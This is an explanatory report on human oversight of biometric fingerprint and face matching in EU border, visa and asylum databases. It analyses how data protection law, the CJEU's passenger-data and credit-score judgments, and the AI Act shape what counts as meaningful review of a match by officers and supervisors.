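# Human oversight of biometric matching in EU migration and border databases

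## The databases, the shared matching service and the two layers of human oversight

The European Union keeps central databases on people who apply for a visa or for asylum, enter from outside its borders, or come under a police or immigration alert. Border guards, consular staff, asylum officers and police in the member states search these databases every day, often with a fingerprint or a facial photograph instead of a name. Each database used to have its own search tools. Two 2019 regulations introduced shared software for all of them, which lets officials search several at once and can link records that seem to belong to one person. Lawmakers called this interoperability. An EU agency, eu-LISA, builds and runs the central systems.

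A match can lead an officer to refuse entry, make an arrest or send an asylum seeker back to another member state, and matching software makes mistakes. EU law therefore provides for two layers of human oversight. An official checks the result in each case before acting on it, and independent authorities supervise the databases and the officials who use them.

### Six databases

The Schengen Information System (SIS), the Visa Information System (VIS) and Eurodac, the asylum database, have run for years. The Entry/Exit System (EES), the European Travel Information and Authorisation System (ETIAS) and the European Criminal Records Information System for third-country nationals (ECRIS-TCN) are newer, and only the EES has started operating.

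| System | Whom it records | Fingerprint and face data | Main users | Running in December 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIS | People under an alert, such as wanted or missing people and those with an entry ban or an order to leave | Fingerprints, palm prints, facial images | Police, border, visa and immigration authorities | Yes |
| VIS | Visa applicants | Fingerprints, facial images | Consulates, border and asylum authorities; police under conditions | Yes |
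| Eurodac | Asylum seekers, people caught crossing a border irregularly, people staying without legal grounds | Fingerprints; facial images since June 2026 | Asylum and border authorities; authorised police | Yes, in a new version since 12 June 2026 |
| EES | Non-EU visitors on short stays | Four fingerprints and a facial image; no fingerprints under age 12 | Border officers; police | Yes, but nine countries have leave to delay full biometric checks |
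| ETIAS | Visitors who need no visa | None | ETIAS units, border officers | No; planned for 2027 |
| ECRIS-TCN | Non-EU nationals and stateless people with a conviction in the EU | Fingerprints, facial images | Authorities looking for the state that holds a criminal record | Still in preparation in June 2026 |

A search can find only what the systems hold. Eurodac had 7.1 million sets of fingerprints when its statistics for 2025 came out, according to Biometric Update's *Eurodac rollout exposes uneven readiness across EU*, but it began to process faces only in June 2026, so a search by face alone could initially find few, if any, of those older records. The EES takes no fingerprints from children under 12, according to Biometric Update's *EES to be fully operational by April 2026*, which cites information from eu-LISA. Biometric matching for these children therefore relies on the face alone,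 and children's faces change quickly.

### From the kiosk to the officer's screen

A Canadian adult arriving in the Schengen area for the first time since the EES began does not need a visa. She scans her passport, looks into a camera and puts four fingers on a scanner, either at a self-service kiosk, if the country has installed them, or at the officer's desk. *New System*, an August 2026 assessment of the EES by the Austrian newspaper Krone, gives an average registration time of about 70 seconds.

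Her images belong in the common identity repository (CIR), a shared store for the identity and biometric data of every system except SIS, which keeps its own. The shared biometric matching service (sBMS) runs an automated quality check on them and, if they pass, computes a template from each. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2019/818* (2019), one of the two interoperability laws, defines a template as "a mathematical representation obtained by feature extraction". In practice it is a set of numbers. For a fingerprint, the numbers typically describe where ridges end or fork. For a face, they usually come from a neural network trained to produce similar numbers for photographs of the same person and very different numbers for photographs of different people.

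Vavoula (2024), in *Algorithmic Accountability Through the “Human over the Loop”*, points out that a template keeps only the features of the sample that the algorithm selects. Officers cannot read templates, so anyone checking the software's work has to go back to the images. The sBMS attaches to each template a reference to the database and record it came from, and keeps the templates of different databases logically separate.

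Officials can use the templates in two ways. Verification, or a 1:1 comparison, compares the traveller with the one record she claims as her own. Identification, or a 1:N search, compares her with all N records in a database to establish who she is. On a first visit, the EES has no record under her name to verify against, and only a 1:N search can reveal that her fingerprints are already on file under a different name. On later visits, a quick verification is enough, according to EUbusiness.

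Either way, the software gives each pair of templates a similarity score s(x, y), where x is the template from the kiosk and y is a stored one. Whoever configures the system sets a threshold t, and the software reports a match when s(x, y) ≥ t. Verification needs one comparison. Identification in principle needs one for each of the N stored records, and it returns those that meet the threshold as candidate matches. Raising t makes the software miss some genuine matches, while lowering it produces more false ones. At the same t, a search through millions of records is also more likely to produce a false match than a 1:1 comparison, because each additional record could resemble x by chance.

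The legal definitions barely account for uncertainty in matching. The European Parliament and Council defined a match as "the existence of a correspondence as a result of an automated comparison". A match in law is thus the system's output before any person has looked at it, and the definition does not include a score or a degree of confidence. In the same article, the legislators described fingerprint data as enabling "accurate and conclusive comparisons on a person's identity". That description overstates what a smudged scan or a worn fingertip can show, and it is an awkward starting point for an official whose job is to doubt the result.

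The answer reaches the officer through the European search portal (ESP). The officer sends one query, and the portal passes it to the EU databases, Europol's data and two Interpol databases on travel documents, then shows the replies on a single screen. eu-LISA sets up a profile for each category of user, which fixes the search fields, the databases the query reaches and the kinds of data that can come back. The portal shows each database's reply as soon as it arrives, so the officer may see some replies before others. Replies normally show which database they came from, except in certain police identity checks. The portal gives no information about databases the officer has no right to access. A border guard may therefore be judging a match on only part of the data the EU holds about the traveller, with no indication on the screen that more exists.

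The Canadian's journey does not include the multiple-identity detector (MID) because eu-LISA is still building it. The MID will compare new and changed records with those in the other databases, using the sBMS for fingerprints and faces and a text comparison for names and passport details. When it finds similar data, it will store a link, coloured yellow if an official has to decide what the similarity means.

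Such searches can link the same biometric data to different names even when nobody has committed fraud. Belgian authorities recorded 108 matches within three months, according to Krone, and in 61% of them, about 66 cases, the same biometric data led to different names. Krone presents this as proof that the EES catches people travelling under false identities, and the system surely does catch some. The Brussels Times' *EU digital border system flags security risks with 150 million crossings tracked* reports the Commission's account of a man stopped at border checks in February 2026, after the system showed three earlier attempts to enter under other identities. But one person can also appear under two names because of a marriage, a new spelling of an Arabic or Cyrillic name, or an earlier typing error. A false match can also produce two names, by wrongly linking the records of two people.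 Krone gives no breakdown of the 66 cases, so we can't tell how many involved fraud, a harmless difference in records or a software mistake.

### What is running

The sBMS came first, and the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2025/875* (2025) set its start for 19 May 2025. The Commission acted on eu-LISA's declarations that it had successfully tested the service and the data-quality controls with the member states' authorities. The Commission cited no test by an outside body.

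The portal followed on 12 June 2026, under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/1155* (2026). The Commission adopted that decision on 28 May, along with *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/1156* (2026) for the CIR, which had to start within 30 days. *A major EU border system goes live today* (Mokrani, 2026) reported that two interoperability tools entered service on 12 June. The other was almost certainly the CIR, since Biometric Update's *EU rolls out new Eurodac system with facial biometrics, interoperability* describes the Eurodac launched that day as connected to the CIR, the portal and the sBMS.

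There is no firm date for the MID. Biometric Update's *EU target for interoperable police border biometrics databases delayed until 2027* reported a 2023 timetable that placed it last in the sequence, with completion in 2027. In June 2026 eu-LISA was still working on the connection between Eurodac and the MID. Its management board has adopted an interoperability roadmap for 2027–2028, so completion could come after 2027. Until the MID starts, its coloured links exist only as a design, and nobody can observe how officials deal with them in ordinary work.

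The new Eurodac launched unevenly on the same day as the EU's Pact on Migration and Asylum. Eleven days before the launch, only 11 of the 27 member states had declared their systems fully set up, according to Biometric Update. Slovenia's parliament passed the necessary law after the launch date. A technical fault during a scheduled update also disrupted the service for several countries at the start. A Commission spokesman called this normal for a first day.

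The EES has had the most complicated rollout. It started at some border crossings on 12 October 2025, and the Commission declared it fully operational in 29 countries on 10 April 2026 (statement carried by PubAffairs Bruxelles, *Commission welcomes the fully operational Entry/Exit System*). That description fits the legal position better than practice at the border. During the summer, some countries switched the system off at peak times, according to Politico reporting relayed in UA.News' *Commissioner Brunner calls for airport queues to be eliminated by Christmas*. The rule that allowed such suspensions expired on 6 September. Eight days later, Liang (2026) reported in *EU lets 9 Schengen countries delay full EES biometric checks* that EU officials had informally allowed countries to delay full biometric checks indefinitely. In October, Commission president Ursula von der Leyen wrote to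 the states that had not finished, asking them to do so by the end of the year (letter summarised in Newsbomb's *Επιστολή Φον ντερ Λάιεν*).

The EES is very large but incomplete. By October it had registered nearly 230 million entries and exits at about 1,500 crossing points, according to figures that UA.News attributes to Magnus Brunner, the commissioner for migration. But someone who crossed at a busy airport in July may not have been fingerprinted, in which case a later 1:N fingerprint search could not find them.

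The queues also affect the human check. According to the Belgian interior minister's office, Brussels Airport can handle 500 to 600 passengers an hour from non-Schengen flights, but on busy days nearly 3,500 arrive between six and ten in the morning, or roughly 875 an hour. Officers who question a match on those mornings do so while the queue grows. The airport and airline associations ACI Europe and Airlines for Europe want faster processing. In October they asked for an end to "double verification", measures to prevent duplicate EES profiles and a permanent option to suspend the system in part, according to CAPA - Centre for Aviation's *ACI EUROPE and A4E call for 'immediate' EES operational changes* (2026). Preventing duplicates is important regardless of the merits of the other requests, because a traveller given two profiles by clerical error can later appear to have two identities.

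ETIAS has missed its latest target, the last quarter of 2026. Von der Leyen's October letter moved the launch to 2027, and the Commission says it will set the date once the necessary conditions are in place, according to Kurir's *Uskoro nova pravila putovanja u Evropsku uniju!*. Poland reportedly expects a launch between April and June, according to Narcity's *Les Canadiens devront payer pour voyager dans 30 pays d'Europe*. Because ETIAS will hold no fingerprints or faces, the delay matters little for biometric matching, but it will affect the MID, which is to compare the names and passport details of ETIAS applicants with records elsewhere.

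### Where machine learning comes in

Vavoula reviewed the laws on the databases and on interoperability and found that none uses the term "AI". Yet the AI Act, the EU's 2024 general law on artificial intelligence, lists those same laws in an article on AI systems that form part of large-scale IT systems. This suggests that the legislators expected the databases or the systems connecting them to use AI.

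It is fairly clear that the systems use AI to match faces. Vavoula cites a statement by eu-LISA's deputy director that facial recognition in the systems will rely on AI, and a 2020 report in which the agency said that the EES would use machine learning for biometric matching. Both predate the start of the sBMS, so they are evidence of what eu-LISA planned rather than of how the running software works. But nearly all current face recognition uses machine learning, so an exception here would be surprising.

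It is less clear whether fingerprint matching uses machine learning. Programs can compare the positions of ridge points without a learned model, and for the use of AI on fingerprints Vavoula cites only research proposals, such as neural networks for scarred or damaged fingers. But the agency's remark about the EES concerned biometric matching in general, and the EES takes fingerprints as well as faces, so machine learning may well be used for both.

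The MID's comparison of names may or may not use AI. In a delegated regulation, the Commission listed the cases in which two sets of identity data count as similar: known transliterations, a first name and surname in swapped order, a hyphen present in only one record, and a reversed day and month. It left eu-LISA to turn the list into an algorithm. Ordinary code can apply such rules, and Vavoula claims only that the text comparison could rely on AI. The Commission can ask eu-LISA to adjust the algorithm if it sends too many harmless links to officials, and an outsider would struggle to tell whether an adjustment had introduced a learned model.

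Frontex, the EU border agency, has objected to calling the planned ETIAS risk screening an "algorithm" and prefers "filtering queries", although the ETIAS regulation itself uses the word "algorithm".

This uncertainty makes both layers of oversight harder in practice. A learned face-matching model produces a score without a reason that an officer could examine, so the officer has to judge the match from the images and the surrounding facts. Vavoula asks how supervisors can supervise AI at all if they do not know whether a system contains any, or where.

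### In, on and over the loop

Writers on automation describe a person's position relative to "the loop", the cycle in which a system takes in data and produces a result that someone or something acts on. The terms for these positions are not settled, and one has two quite different meanings.

A human in the loop takes part in the individual decision. In these databases, this human is the border guard, consular officer or asylum official who decides whether a candidate match is the same person before anyone acts on it. Vavoula defines the idea more broadly as human input and expertise across the life of an AI system, which would include the engineers. The narrower meaning is more useful for biometric matching because harm is done or prevented in individual cases.

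A human on the loop watches a system act by itself and can step in. The closest example at a border is an officer in charge of a row of automated gates. A traveller whose face matches her record walks through without the officer deciding anything. If the gate stays shut, the officer takes over and is then in the loop for that traveller, so the same person can hold both roles within a minute.

"Over the loop" has two meanings. Singapore's Model AI Governance Framework, a widely cited set of guidelines for companies, uses it for someone who monitors a running system and can take control when something goes wrong, which is close to what others call "on the loop". Vavoula uses it for external supervision by the national data protection authorities, the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees EU bodies such as eu-LISA, and the market surveillance authorities that enforce the AI Act.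 She also includes two boards that advise on fundamental rights in the screening of ETIAS and visa applicants, though these have no power to audit. Unlike the operator in Singapore's framework, who works for the organisation running the system and can stop it on the spot, Vavoula's supervisors are outside that organisation and usually act after the event. They can, however, examine thousands of cases and the system itself. From here on, "over the loop" has only Vavoula's meaning, and the officer watching the gates is "on the loop".

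The two layers also work from different evidence. An officer has the traveller, the images and the portal's results, while a supervisor depends heavily on records kept by others. Under the European Parliament and Council's regulation, eu-LISA must log which state or agency launched a portal search, the user profile, the date and time, and the databases searched. It must erase the log after a year unless it is still needed for a monitoring procedure. Member states keep their own logs of searches by their staff. The details eu-LISA must log do not include whether the officer accepted or rejected the match, or how long he or she looked at it. To find out, supervisors must consult national case files or observe the work in person. Vavoula argues for regular, continuing supervision on the spot at borders, in visa offices and during immigration checks.

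## What data protection law and the EU courts require of human review

Supervisors need a standard for judging whether an officer who confirms a biometric match has really checked it, but no single EU text provides one. Most of that standard comes from the data protection rules on automated decisions, regulators' guidance on those rules, and two judgments of the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), one about airline passengers and the other about credit scores. Neither case involved fingerprints or faces, so applying the judgments to biometric matching requires some argument.

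### Decisions that no human takes

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to "a decision based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. In *SCHUFA Holding (Scoring)* (2023), a case about credit scores, the CJEU held that this right is a prohibition in principle, which applies even if the person never invokes it. Mike (2026), in *Another View on Article 22 GDPR*, calls it a qualified prohibition because the article has exceptions. The decision may be necessary for a contract, the person may explicitly consent, or EU or national law may authorise it with suitable safeguards. Only the last exception is realistic at a border, because a traveller has no contract with the state and her consent means little if she can't enter without giving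 it.

*Interoperability of EU Information Systems* (Vavoula, 2020) points out that the photographs and fingerprints in the EU databases are special categories of personal data. Article 22 allows solely automated decisions based on such data only with explicit consent or for reasons of substantial public interest set out in law, and it again requires safeguards. A state that wanted to let software alone refuse entry on the basis of a face match would have to legislate for it and meet both the general conditions for automated decisions and these stricter ones for biometric data.

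The Law Enforcement Directive and Regulation 2018/1725 also contain similar rules. The directive covers police work and takes effect through national legislation. The regulation covers EU institutions and agencies, with a separate provision for those that handle data in criminal matters.

| Rule | Whom it binds | Effects that trigger it | What can lift the ban | Extra condition for biometric data |
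|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | National border, visa and asylum authorities | Legal or similarly significant | Contract, explicit consent, or EU or national law with safeguards | Explicit consent or substantial public interest set out in law, plus safeguards |
| Law Enforcement Directive, Article 11 | Police and others when they prevent, investigate or prosecute crime | Adverse legal effects, or significant ones | EU or national law with safeguards, including a right to human intervention | Suitable safeguards |
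| Regulation 2018/1725, Article 24 | EU institutions and agencies in general | As in the GDPR | Contract, explicit consent, or EU law with safeguards | As in the GDPR |
| Regulation 2018/1725, Article 77 | EU agencies handling operational data in criminal matters, such as Europol | Adverse legal effects, or similarly significant ones | EU law with safeguards, including a right to human intervention | Suitable safeguards |

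The purpose of a search determines whether the GDPR or the directive applies, regardless of which agency the officer works for. A border guard who checks a visitor's fingerprints against the EES to decide whether she may enter works under the GDPR. A detective who searches Eurodac for the owner of a fingerprint from a murder scene works under the directive. If the border guard's search turns up an arrest warrant and she detains the visitor, the directive probably takes over from that point. Such switches will be common because police have at least some access to every one of the databases. Vavoula sees this access as blurring the line between immigration and criminal law.

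The difference in wording hardly matters for a refusal of entry or an arrest, since both are plainly adverse. It matters more when an automated gate lets someone in. The directive's rule is aimed at harmful decisions, but the GDPR's rule does not contain the word "adverse", and letting someone into the country arguably has a legal effect. States can cite the Schengen Borders Code, the EU's rulebook for border checks, which permits such gates under a border guard's supervision.

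The EU agency eu-LISA runs the matching software but does not decide who may enter, so a rule about decisions seldom applies to it directly. Such a rule is more relevant to Frontex, whose ETIAS Central Unit will check whether a travel applicant corresponds to the record that an automated search has returned. Regulation 2018/1725 will govern that check.

All four provisions cover only decisions based "solely" on automated processing. Read literally, that word would let an authority avoid the prohibition by having an officer approve each result without checking it.

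### The token-gesture test

The EU's data protection authorities tried to close that loophole soon after the GDPR became law. The Article 29 Working Party, their joint body at the time, issued guidelines requiring oversight to be meaningful "rather than just a token gesture", according to Hunton's *Article 29 Working Party Releases Guidelines on Automated Individual Decision-Making and Profiling*. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and should thoroughly assess all the relevant data, including anything the person concerned adds.

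The guidelines also treat a decision as solely automated if human involvement is fabricated, for example when someone routinely applies the machine's output without any actual influence on the result. The Working Party gave refusal of admission to a country as an example of a legal effect, so it had border decisions in mind. It also wanted organisations to record in their data protection impact assessments how far humans are involved and at what stage.

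A border officer may lack either the authority or the competence to review a match properly. An officer who can accept a match alone but needs a superior's approval to reject one will usually accept it when she is busy. Comparing fingerprints is also a trained skill, so a guard with the power to reject a match may be unable to tell that it is wrong. An expert in a back office can read the prints but never hears the traveller's explanation. Neither the guard nor the expert alone quite fits the Working Party's description of a reviewer, though the two together might.

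The guidelines do not bind the courts, but they matter because the authorities that wrote them also enforce the law. Their main gap is that they do not specify how much time a meaningful check needs or how a supervisor could prove that a reviewer had no influence.

### What the passenger-data judgment requires

EU law requires airlines to send booking details, or passenger name records (PNR), to a passenger information unit in each member state. The unit uses software to compare them with databases and with criteria intended to identify people who may be involved in terrorism or serious crime. A Belgian human rights association challenged Belgium's law implementing these rules. In *Ligue des droits humains* (2022), the CJEU upheld the EU's PNR Directive only by interpreting it strictly, and much of that interpretation concerns the staff who check the software's results.

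Human reviewers found that at least five out of six people flagged by the automated check in 2018 and 2019 were false positives. The Court attributed these errors to unverified data and pre-determined criteria.

In this check, software first produces a "hit", and a member of the unit then examines it "by non-automated means" to see whether the police or another authority needs to act. The hit becomes a "match" only if the reviewer finds that action is needed. In the interoperability regulations, by contrast, a "match" is a result that still awaits human review.

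The unit may pass a result on only after this individual review. If the reviewer finds nothing that could support a reasonable suspicion, or has reason to believe the result is discriminatory, the unit must not pass it on. The Court applied the duty of review to database hits as well as hits from risk criteria. Its ruling on database hits is the part of the judgment closest to biometric matching, because the reviewer has to find out if the traveller is the person in the alert, whether the search used a name from a booking or a face from a camera.

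Member states must also lay down clear and precise rules for reviewers, and each unit needs objective review criteria, partly so that its staff treat similar cases alike. The criteria should help a reviewer establish whether the hit concerns someone who may be involved in the crimes covered, and whether the automated processing discriminated. The second task is hard for a reviewer looking at a single file, because discrimination often shows only across many cases. *A Directive altered beyond recognition*, a commentary on the judgment, highlights the requirement for objective criteria.

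The unit must document all the processing in this assessment, including the human review, so that others can check whether it was lawful. If the same duty applied to biometric matching, it would require more information than the central search logs must contain.

Authorities may not take an adverse decision based solely on the automated processing. They must take the individual human review into account and, "where applicable", prefer its result to the software's. The CJEU added that the unit, its data protection officer and the national supervisory authority need enough staff and equipment for their reviews. The data protection officer must have access to the criteria and databases the unit uses, and the national authority may audit them.

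In the best-known passage, the Court ruled out self-learning systems (machine learning) "capable of modifying without human intervention or review the assessment ...". It reasoned that the directive's wording allows only "pre-determined" criteria, which excludes criteria that a program can rewrite by itself. It also reasoned that with an opaque system, nobody may be able to understand why the program produced a hit, which could make the individual review redundant and deprive people of an effective remedy.

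Face-matching software normally learns during development and then stays fixed until someone installs a new version, so the argument from "pre-determined" mostly does not apply to it. The argument from opacity is more relevant, because an officer cannot find out why two templates scored above the threshold. But she may not need to know, because she can compare two images and the person in front of her. A PNR reviewer who has no idea why a program flagged a passenger has very little to check. Opacity therefore hinders the review of a match less than the review of a risk profile, as long as the images are good and the officer can compare them well.

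### When the score is the decision

The credit-score case began when a lender refused a loan to a woman, called OQ in the judgment, after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, gave it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA for her data and asked it to delete entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It also argued that its business partners made the actual decisions. The data protection authority in Hesse rejected her complaint, so she went to the administrative court in Wiesbaden, which asked the CJEU whether calculating the score was itself an automated decision.

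In SCHUFA, the CJEU split Article 22 GDPR into three conditions. First, there must be a decision, a concept the Court found broad enough to include calculating a probability. Second, the decision must be based solely on automated processing, and all sides accepted that SCHUFA, a credit agency, was profiling people by automated means. Third, the decision must have legal or similarly significant effects. On this condition, the Court relied on the German court's finding that a bank refused the loan "in almost all cases" when the score was too low. Because the score played a "determining role", calculating it counted as the decision, even though the bank was the one that refused the loan.

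The Court was worried about a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as the decision, SCHUFA would escape Article 22 and the accompanying duty to explain its logic. That duty would fall on the bank, which generally did not have the information.

The ruling therefore applies where a third party "draws strongly" on the score, a phrase the Court did not quantify. Verfassungsblog (2023) observes that the score became a decision because of a finding of fact about how banks behaved. The Court's Advocate General, who advises it before judgment, had proposed a slightly tighter wording, quoted in Cloisters' *CJEU’s first ruling on Article 22 GDPR*, in which the third party draws strongly on the score "in accordance with consistent practice". With either wording, the useful evidence is a pattern across many cases, which a supervisor can find by counting outcomes without having to know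 what a clerk was thinking.

Commentators differ on how far the judgment goes. Matheson's *CJEU delivers important decision on automated decision making under the GDPR* presents it as a ruling on credit reference agencies. A commentary carried by Mondaq on the bank's position concludes that Article 22 applies if an employee's involvement is only apparent, but not if the employee makes the final decision after real reflection. The CJEU returned to automated decisions in February 2025 in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. According to Mondaq's *Signposts from Luxembourg*, that case concerned what an organisation must tell people about the procedure it actually applied, so it offers little help on how much human reliance on an automated result is too much.

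### A match confirmed in seconds

Suppose a search at an airport returns a candidate match from SIS under a different name, with an entry ban. The officer looks at the two photographs for four seconds, clicks to confirm the match and refuses entry. The refusal has legal effects, and formally a human made the decision.

Whether the check is a token gesture depends on more than the four seconds it took. A few seconds may be enough when a visitor says that the record is hers and the two photographs on the screen are sharp. This traveller's record has another name on it, and the officer has not asked him about that or looked at any fingerprints. She has left out relevant data and given him no chance to add any. A supervisor could fairly call her check a token gesture, even if the match is correct.

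The officer would also fail most of the requirements in *Ligue des droits humains*, if they apply to her. The requirements for individual review, clear criteria and records probably do. The CJEU was interpreting a directive that expressly orders review by non-automated means, and each border database has its own rules, so one can reasonably argue that the judgment does not extend to these databases. But the Court read the directive in the light of the rights to privacy, data protection and non-discrimination in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, which also applies to border databases. *The grand gala of PNR litigations* also places PNR schemes in a grey area between border control and law enforcement. The judgment's exclusion of self-learning systems is harder to extend to border databases, because it rests heavily on the word "pre-determined", and the AI Act sets duties for biometric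 systems instead of excluding machine learning from them.

*SCHUFA* is harder to apply because it concerned a credit score, which predicts what someone will do, whereas a biometric match identifies them. A face comparison alone is not profiling under the GDPR, which defines profiling as the evaluation of personal aspects such as reliability or behaviour. Article 22 could still apply, because it covers automated processing "including profiling" and so is not limited to profiling. The distinction may also be less clear for the MID, whose search for identity fraud could, in Vavoula's view, count as analysing a person's reliability or behaviour. She does not regard the MID as a fully fledged profiling tool, however, because an official has to resolve each yellow link.

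A better objection is that a match has no fixed consequence. A low credit score is itself the reason for refusing a loan, whereas a fingerprint match may only confirm that a tourist has visited before. When a match does lead to a refusal, the reason is an entry ban that an authority imposed earlier. But a false match links that ban to the wrong person. The traveller in the example has no ban of his own, so he is refused only because of the match.

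The gap in protection also differs, because SCHUFA was responsible for its own scores, separately from the banks. Under the interoperability regulations, eu-LISA processes the templates on behalf of the national authorities, which remain legally responsible for them. An authority that refuses entry therefore cannot argue that someone else decided the match. In practice, though, its officers may know as little about a similarity score as a bank clerk knows about a credit score.

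On balance, *SCHUFA* should apply to a biometric match when officers routinely confirm such matches without examining them and a serious consequence follows more or less automatically. It should not apply when an officer checks the match against the images and the traveller's account, even if she usually agrees with such matches.

These situations are hard to tell apart, and the phrase "in almost all cases" does not help much. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 candidate matches are false. An excellent officer rejects all 20 and confirms the other 980, so she agrees with the software 98% of the time. A colleague who confirms everything without looking agrees 100% of the time. Both follow the software in almost all cases, but only the first officer catches the errors. With the PNR hits, at least five in six of which were wrong, an agreement rate of 98% would have shown that a reviewer was careless.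 The agreement rate becomes less informative as the software becomes more accurate, but the two officers can still be distinguished by how many of the 20 false matches they reject.

If a match counts as the decision, the authority needs a law that authorises this and provides safeguards. The CJEU held that the safeguards must include measures to minimise errors and the person's rights to obtain human intervention, give their view and challenge the decision. Such authorisation is hard to find for a refusal of entry, because the Schengen Borders Code requires a reasoned decision by an empowered authority. Even under a suitable law, the traveller could insist on a real human check.

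### Criteria for a meaningful review

The following list combines the regulators' test with the two judgments, and its final item is an inference from *SCHUFA*. No court has adopted the list for biometric matching.

1. A person examines the individual match before anyone acts on it against the traveller.
2. That person has the authority to reject the match as easily as to accept it, and colleagues further along give weight to the rejection.
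3. The reviewer has the training to compare the images, or can get help from someone who has.
4. The reviewer sees the evidence behind the match, including the images and the linked record, and considers the traveller's explanation.
5. Written criteria tell reviewers what to check and when to reject a match, so that similar cases get similar answers.
6. Staffing leaves enough time to apply those criteria, even when there is a queue.
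7. The file records the reviewer's conclusion and reasons, and independent supervisors can inspect both the file and the system.
8. Reviewers demonstrably reject a good share of the false matches that reach them.

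## Which duties the AI Act adds, and from when

The AI Act turns several of these criteria into statutory duties. It places some of them on whoever builds the software, whereas the data protection rules mainly bind the authority that uses it. The duties apply only to high-risk AI systems, so an authority has to classify a component to know which duties it has. The deadline for most of the software in the EU's central databases is the end of 2030.

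### Is it AI, and is it high-risk?

The Act defines an AI system as one that infers from its input how to produce outputs such as predictions or recommendations. This excludes software that only carries out rules written by people. A face matcher built with machine learning therefore counts as AI, while fingerprint or name matching by fixed rules might not. But the sBMS matches both faces and fingerprints, so the face matcher probably brings the whole service under the Act unless eu-LISA can show that the two are separate systems.

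Annex III lists the uses that make a system high-risk, and two entries matter most for biometric matching. Point 1(a) covers remote biometric identification in any sector, which means identifying people without their active involvement, typically at a distance. It excludes verification used only to confirm that someone is who they claim to be. Point 7(d) covers AI that public authorities use in migration, asylum or border control for "detecting, recognising or identifying natural persons", except verification of travel documents.

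Either entry makes a system high-risk, but point 1(a) has heavier consequences. Under that point, two people must confirm an identification before anyone acts on it, and an outside assessor can also become involved. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amending law known as the AI Omnibus, lists the types of system for which outside bodies may assess compliance. The only Annex III systems on that list are the biometric ones in point 1. The maker of a system that falls only under point 7(d) assesses it alone. That would continue the practice with the sBMS, which started operating on the basis of eu-LISA's own declaration.

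### The kiosk check

When the Canadian visitor returns for a second trip, a kiosk verifies her face against her EES record. Vavoula places such verification outside the high-risk class, but the exclusion for verification appears only in point 1(a). "Recognising" in point 7(d) could cover a 1:1 comparison, since Vavoula uses biometric recognition as the umbrella term for verification and identification. The exception for travel documents probably applies if the kiosk compares her face with the photograph in her passport chip, but her EES record is not a travel document. Vavoula's reading is still the better one, because legislators who excluded verification by name under biometrics are unlikely to have brought it back through one word in the migration entry.

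The exclusion for verification covers only software that does nothing else. A matcher inside the kiosk that performs only 1:1 checks can rely on it. If the kiosk sends the template to the sBMS, the comparison runs in a system that also performs 1:N searches, so verification is not that system's sole purpose. Because the Act classifies systems by their intended purpose rather than classifying each search separately, the same check could fall inside or outside the high-risk class depending on where it runs.

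Vavoula objects to the exclusion because verification algorithms are less reliable for Black people and for women. A traveller falsely rejected at a kiosk is delayed and may come under suspicion, but an officer usually then makes the decision. This human review is a reasonable argument for lighter duties, but it does not explain why the maker of a verification system should have no duty under the Act to examine whether its errors affect some groups more than others.

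### The search through all records

On the Canadian's first trip, the sBMS searched all the EES records for her fingerprints. She was actively involved because she put her fingers on the scanner, so the search was not remote. It was still identification in border control, which makes the system high-risk under point 7(d).

If police take a facial image from a station camera and search for it in SIS, the person has no part in the process, and point 1(a) applies to the same matching service. The SIS rules already allow authorities to identify people by facial image at regular border crossing points, and the Commission may add other circumstances. Vavoula cites a 2020 report, prepared by Deloitte with the Commission, that discussed using cameras at border points to detect people under SIS alerts. The Act does not define active involvement, so other cases are harder to classify. An asylum seeker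 whose fingers an officer presses onto a scanner is involved, but has little choice. Someone who left a fingerprint at a crime scene took no part in the search, but nobody captured the print from a distance.

Article 6(3) offers a way out of the high-risk class for a system that poses no significant risk of harm, including because it does not materially influence decisions. One of four conditions must also apply:

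- the system performs a narrow procedural task;
- it improves the result of work that a person has already completed;
- it detects patterns in earlier decisions, or departures from them, without replacing human assessment;
- it performs a preparatory task for an assessment.

A system that profiles people always stays in the high-risk class.

eu-LISA could argue that a search which returns candidates for an officer to check is preparatory. The argument is weak for the sBMS, since a match to an entry ban can be an officer's only reason to refuse a traveller. That is a material influence on the outcome, even if the officer reviews the match carefully.

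### The MID as a hybrid

The MID is harder to classify because it has two functions, and Vavoula calls it a hybrid tool. It helps to identify people, which points to point 7(d), and it flags possible identity fraud, which could make it a risk assessment tool under point 7(b). The classification matters because the MID stays high-risk if it profiles people, but if it only identifies them, eu-LISA could use Article 6(3) to take it out of the high-risk class by describing its work as a narrow procedural or preparatory task.

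Vavoula considers that outcome possible, but it is hard to defend because the MID creates white links automatically when it finds that two records clearly belong to one person. No official needs to check a white link before it takes effect, so there is no later human assessment for the MID to prepare. "Preparatory" is a fair description for yellow links, which an official must assess. If the biometric match behind a white link is false, the system will have joined two people's records without human review.

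Tassinari (2025), in *La interoperabilidad en el espacio de libertad, seguridad, y justicia*, assumes that the MID may fall under both the rules for high-risk systems and those for general-purpose AI. The general-purpose rules seem unlikely to apply, because general-purpose models can perform a wide range of tasks, while the MID only compares identity records.

A border authority will rarely decide for itself whether to rely on Article 6(3). Under the AI Act, the system's "provider" makes that decision. eu-LISA is probably the provider, because it has the central software built and puts it into service. National authorities are "deployers", which use the system and depend on eu-LISA's classification.

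### What the design must allow and what staff need

Article 14 mainly binds the provider. Its first paragraph (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 14*) requires the system to be designed so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use, with suitable "human-machine interface tools". The oversight measures must fit the system's risks, autonomy and context of use. The provider builds them in or specifies them for the deployer to carry out.

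The system must enable the people who oversee it to understand its capacities and limits well enough to notice when it malfunctions, stay aware of automation bias, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and interrupt the system. Interrupting the system makes little sense for a border guard, who cannot stop a service that 29 countries are using, so the power that matters for her is deciding the case without the match.

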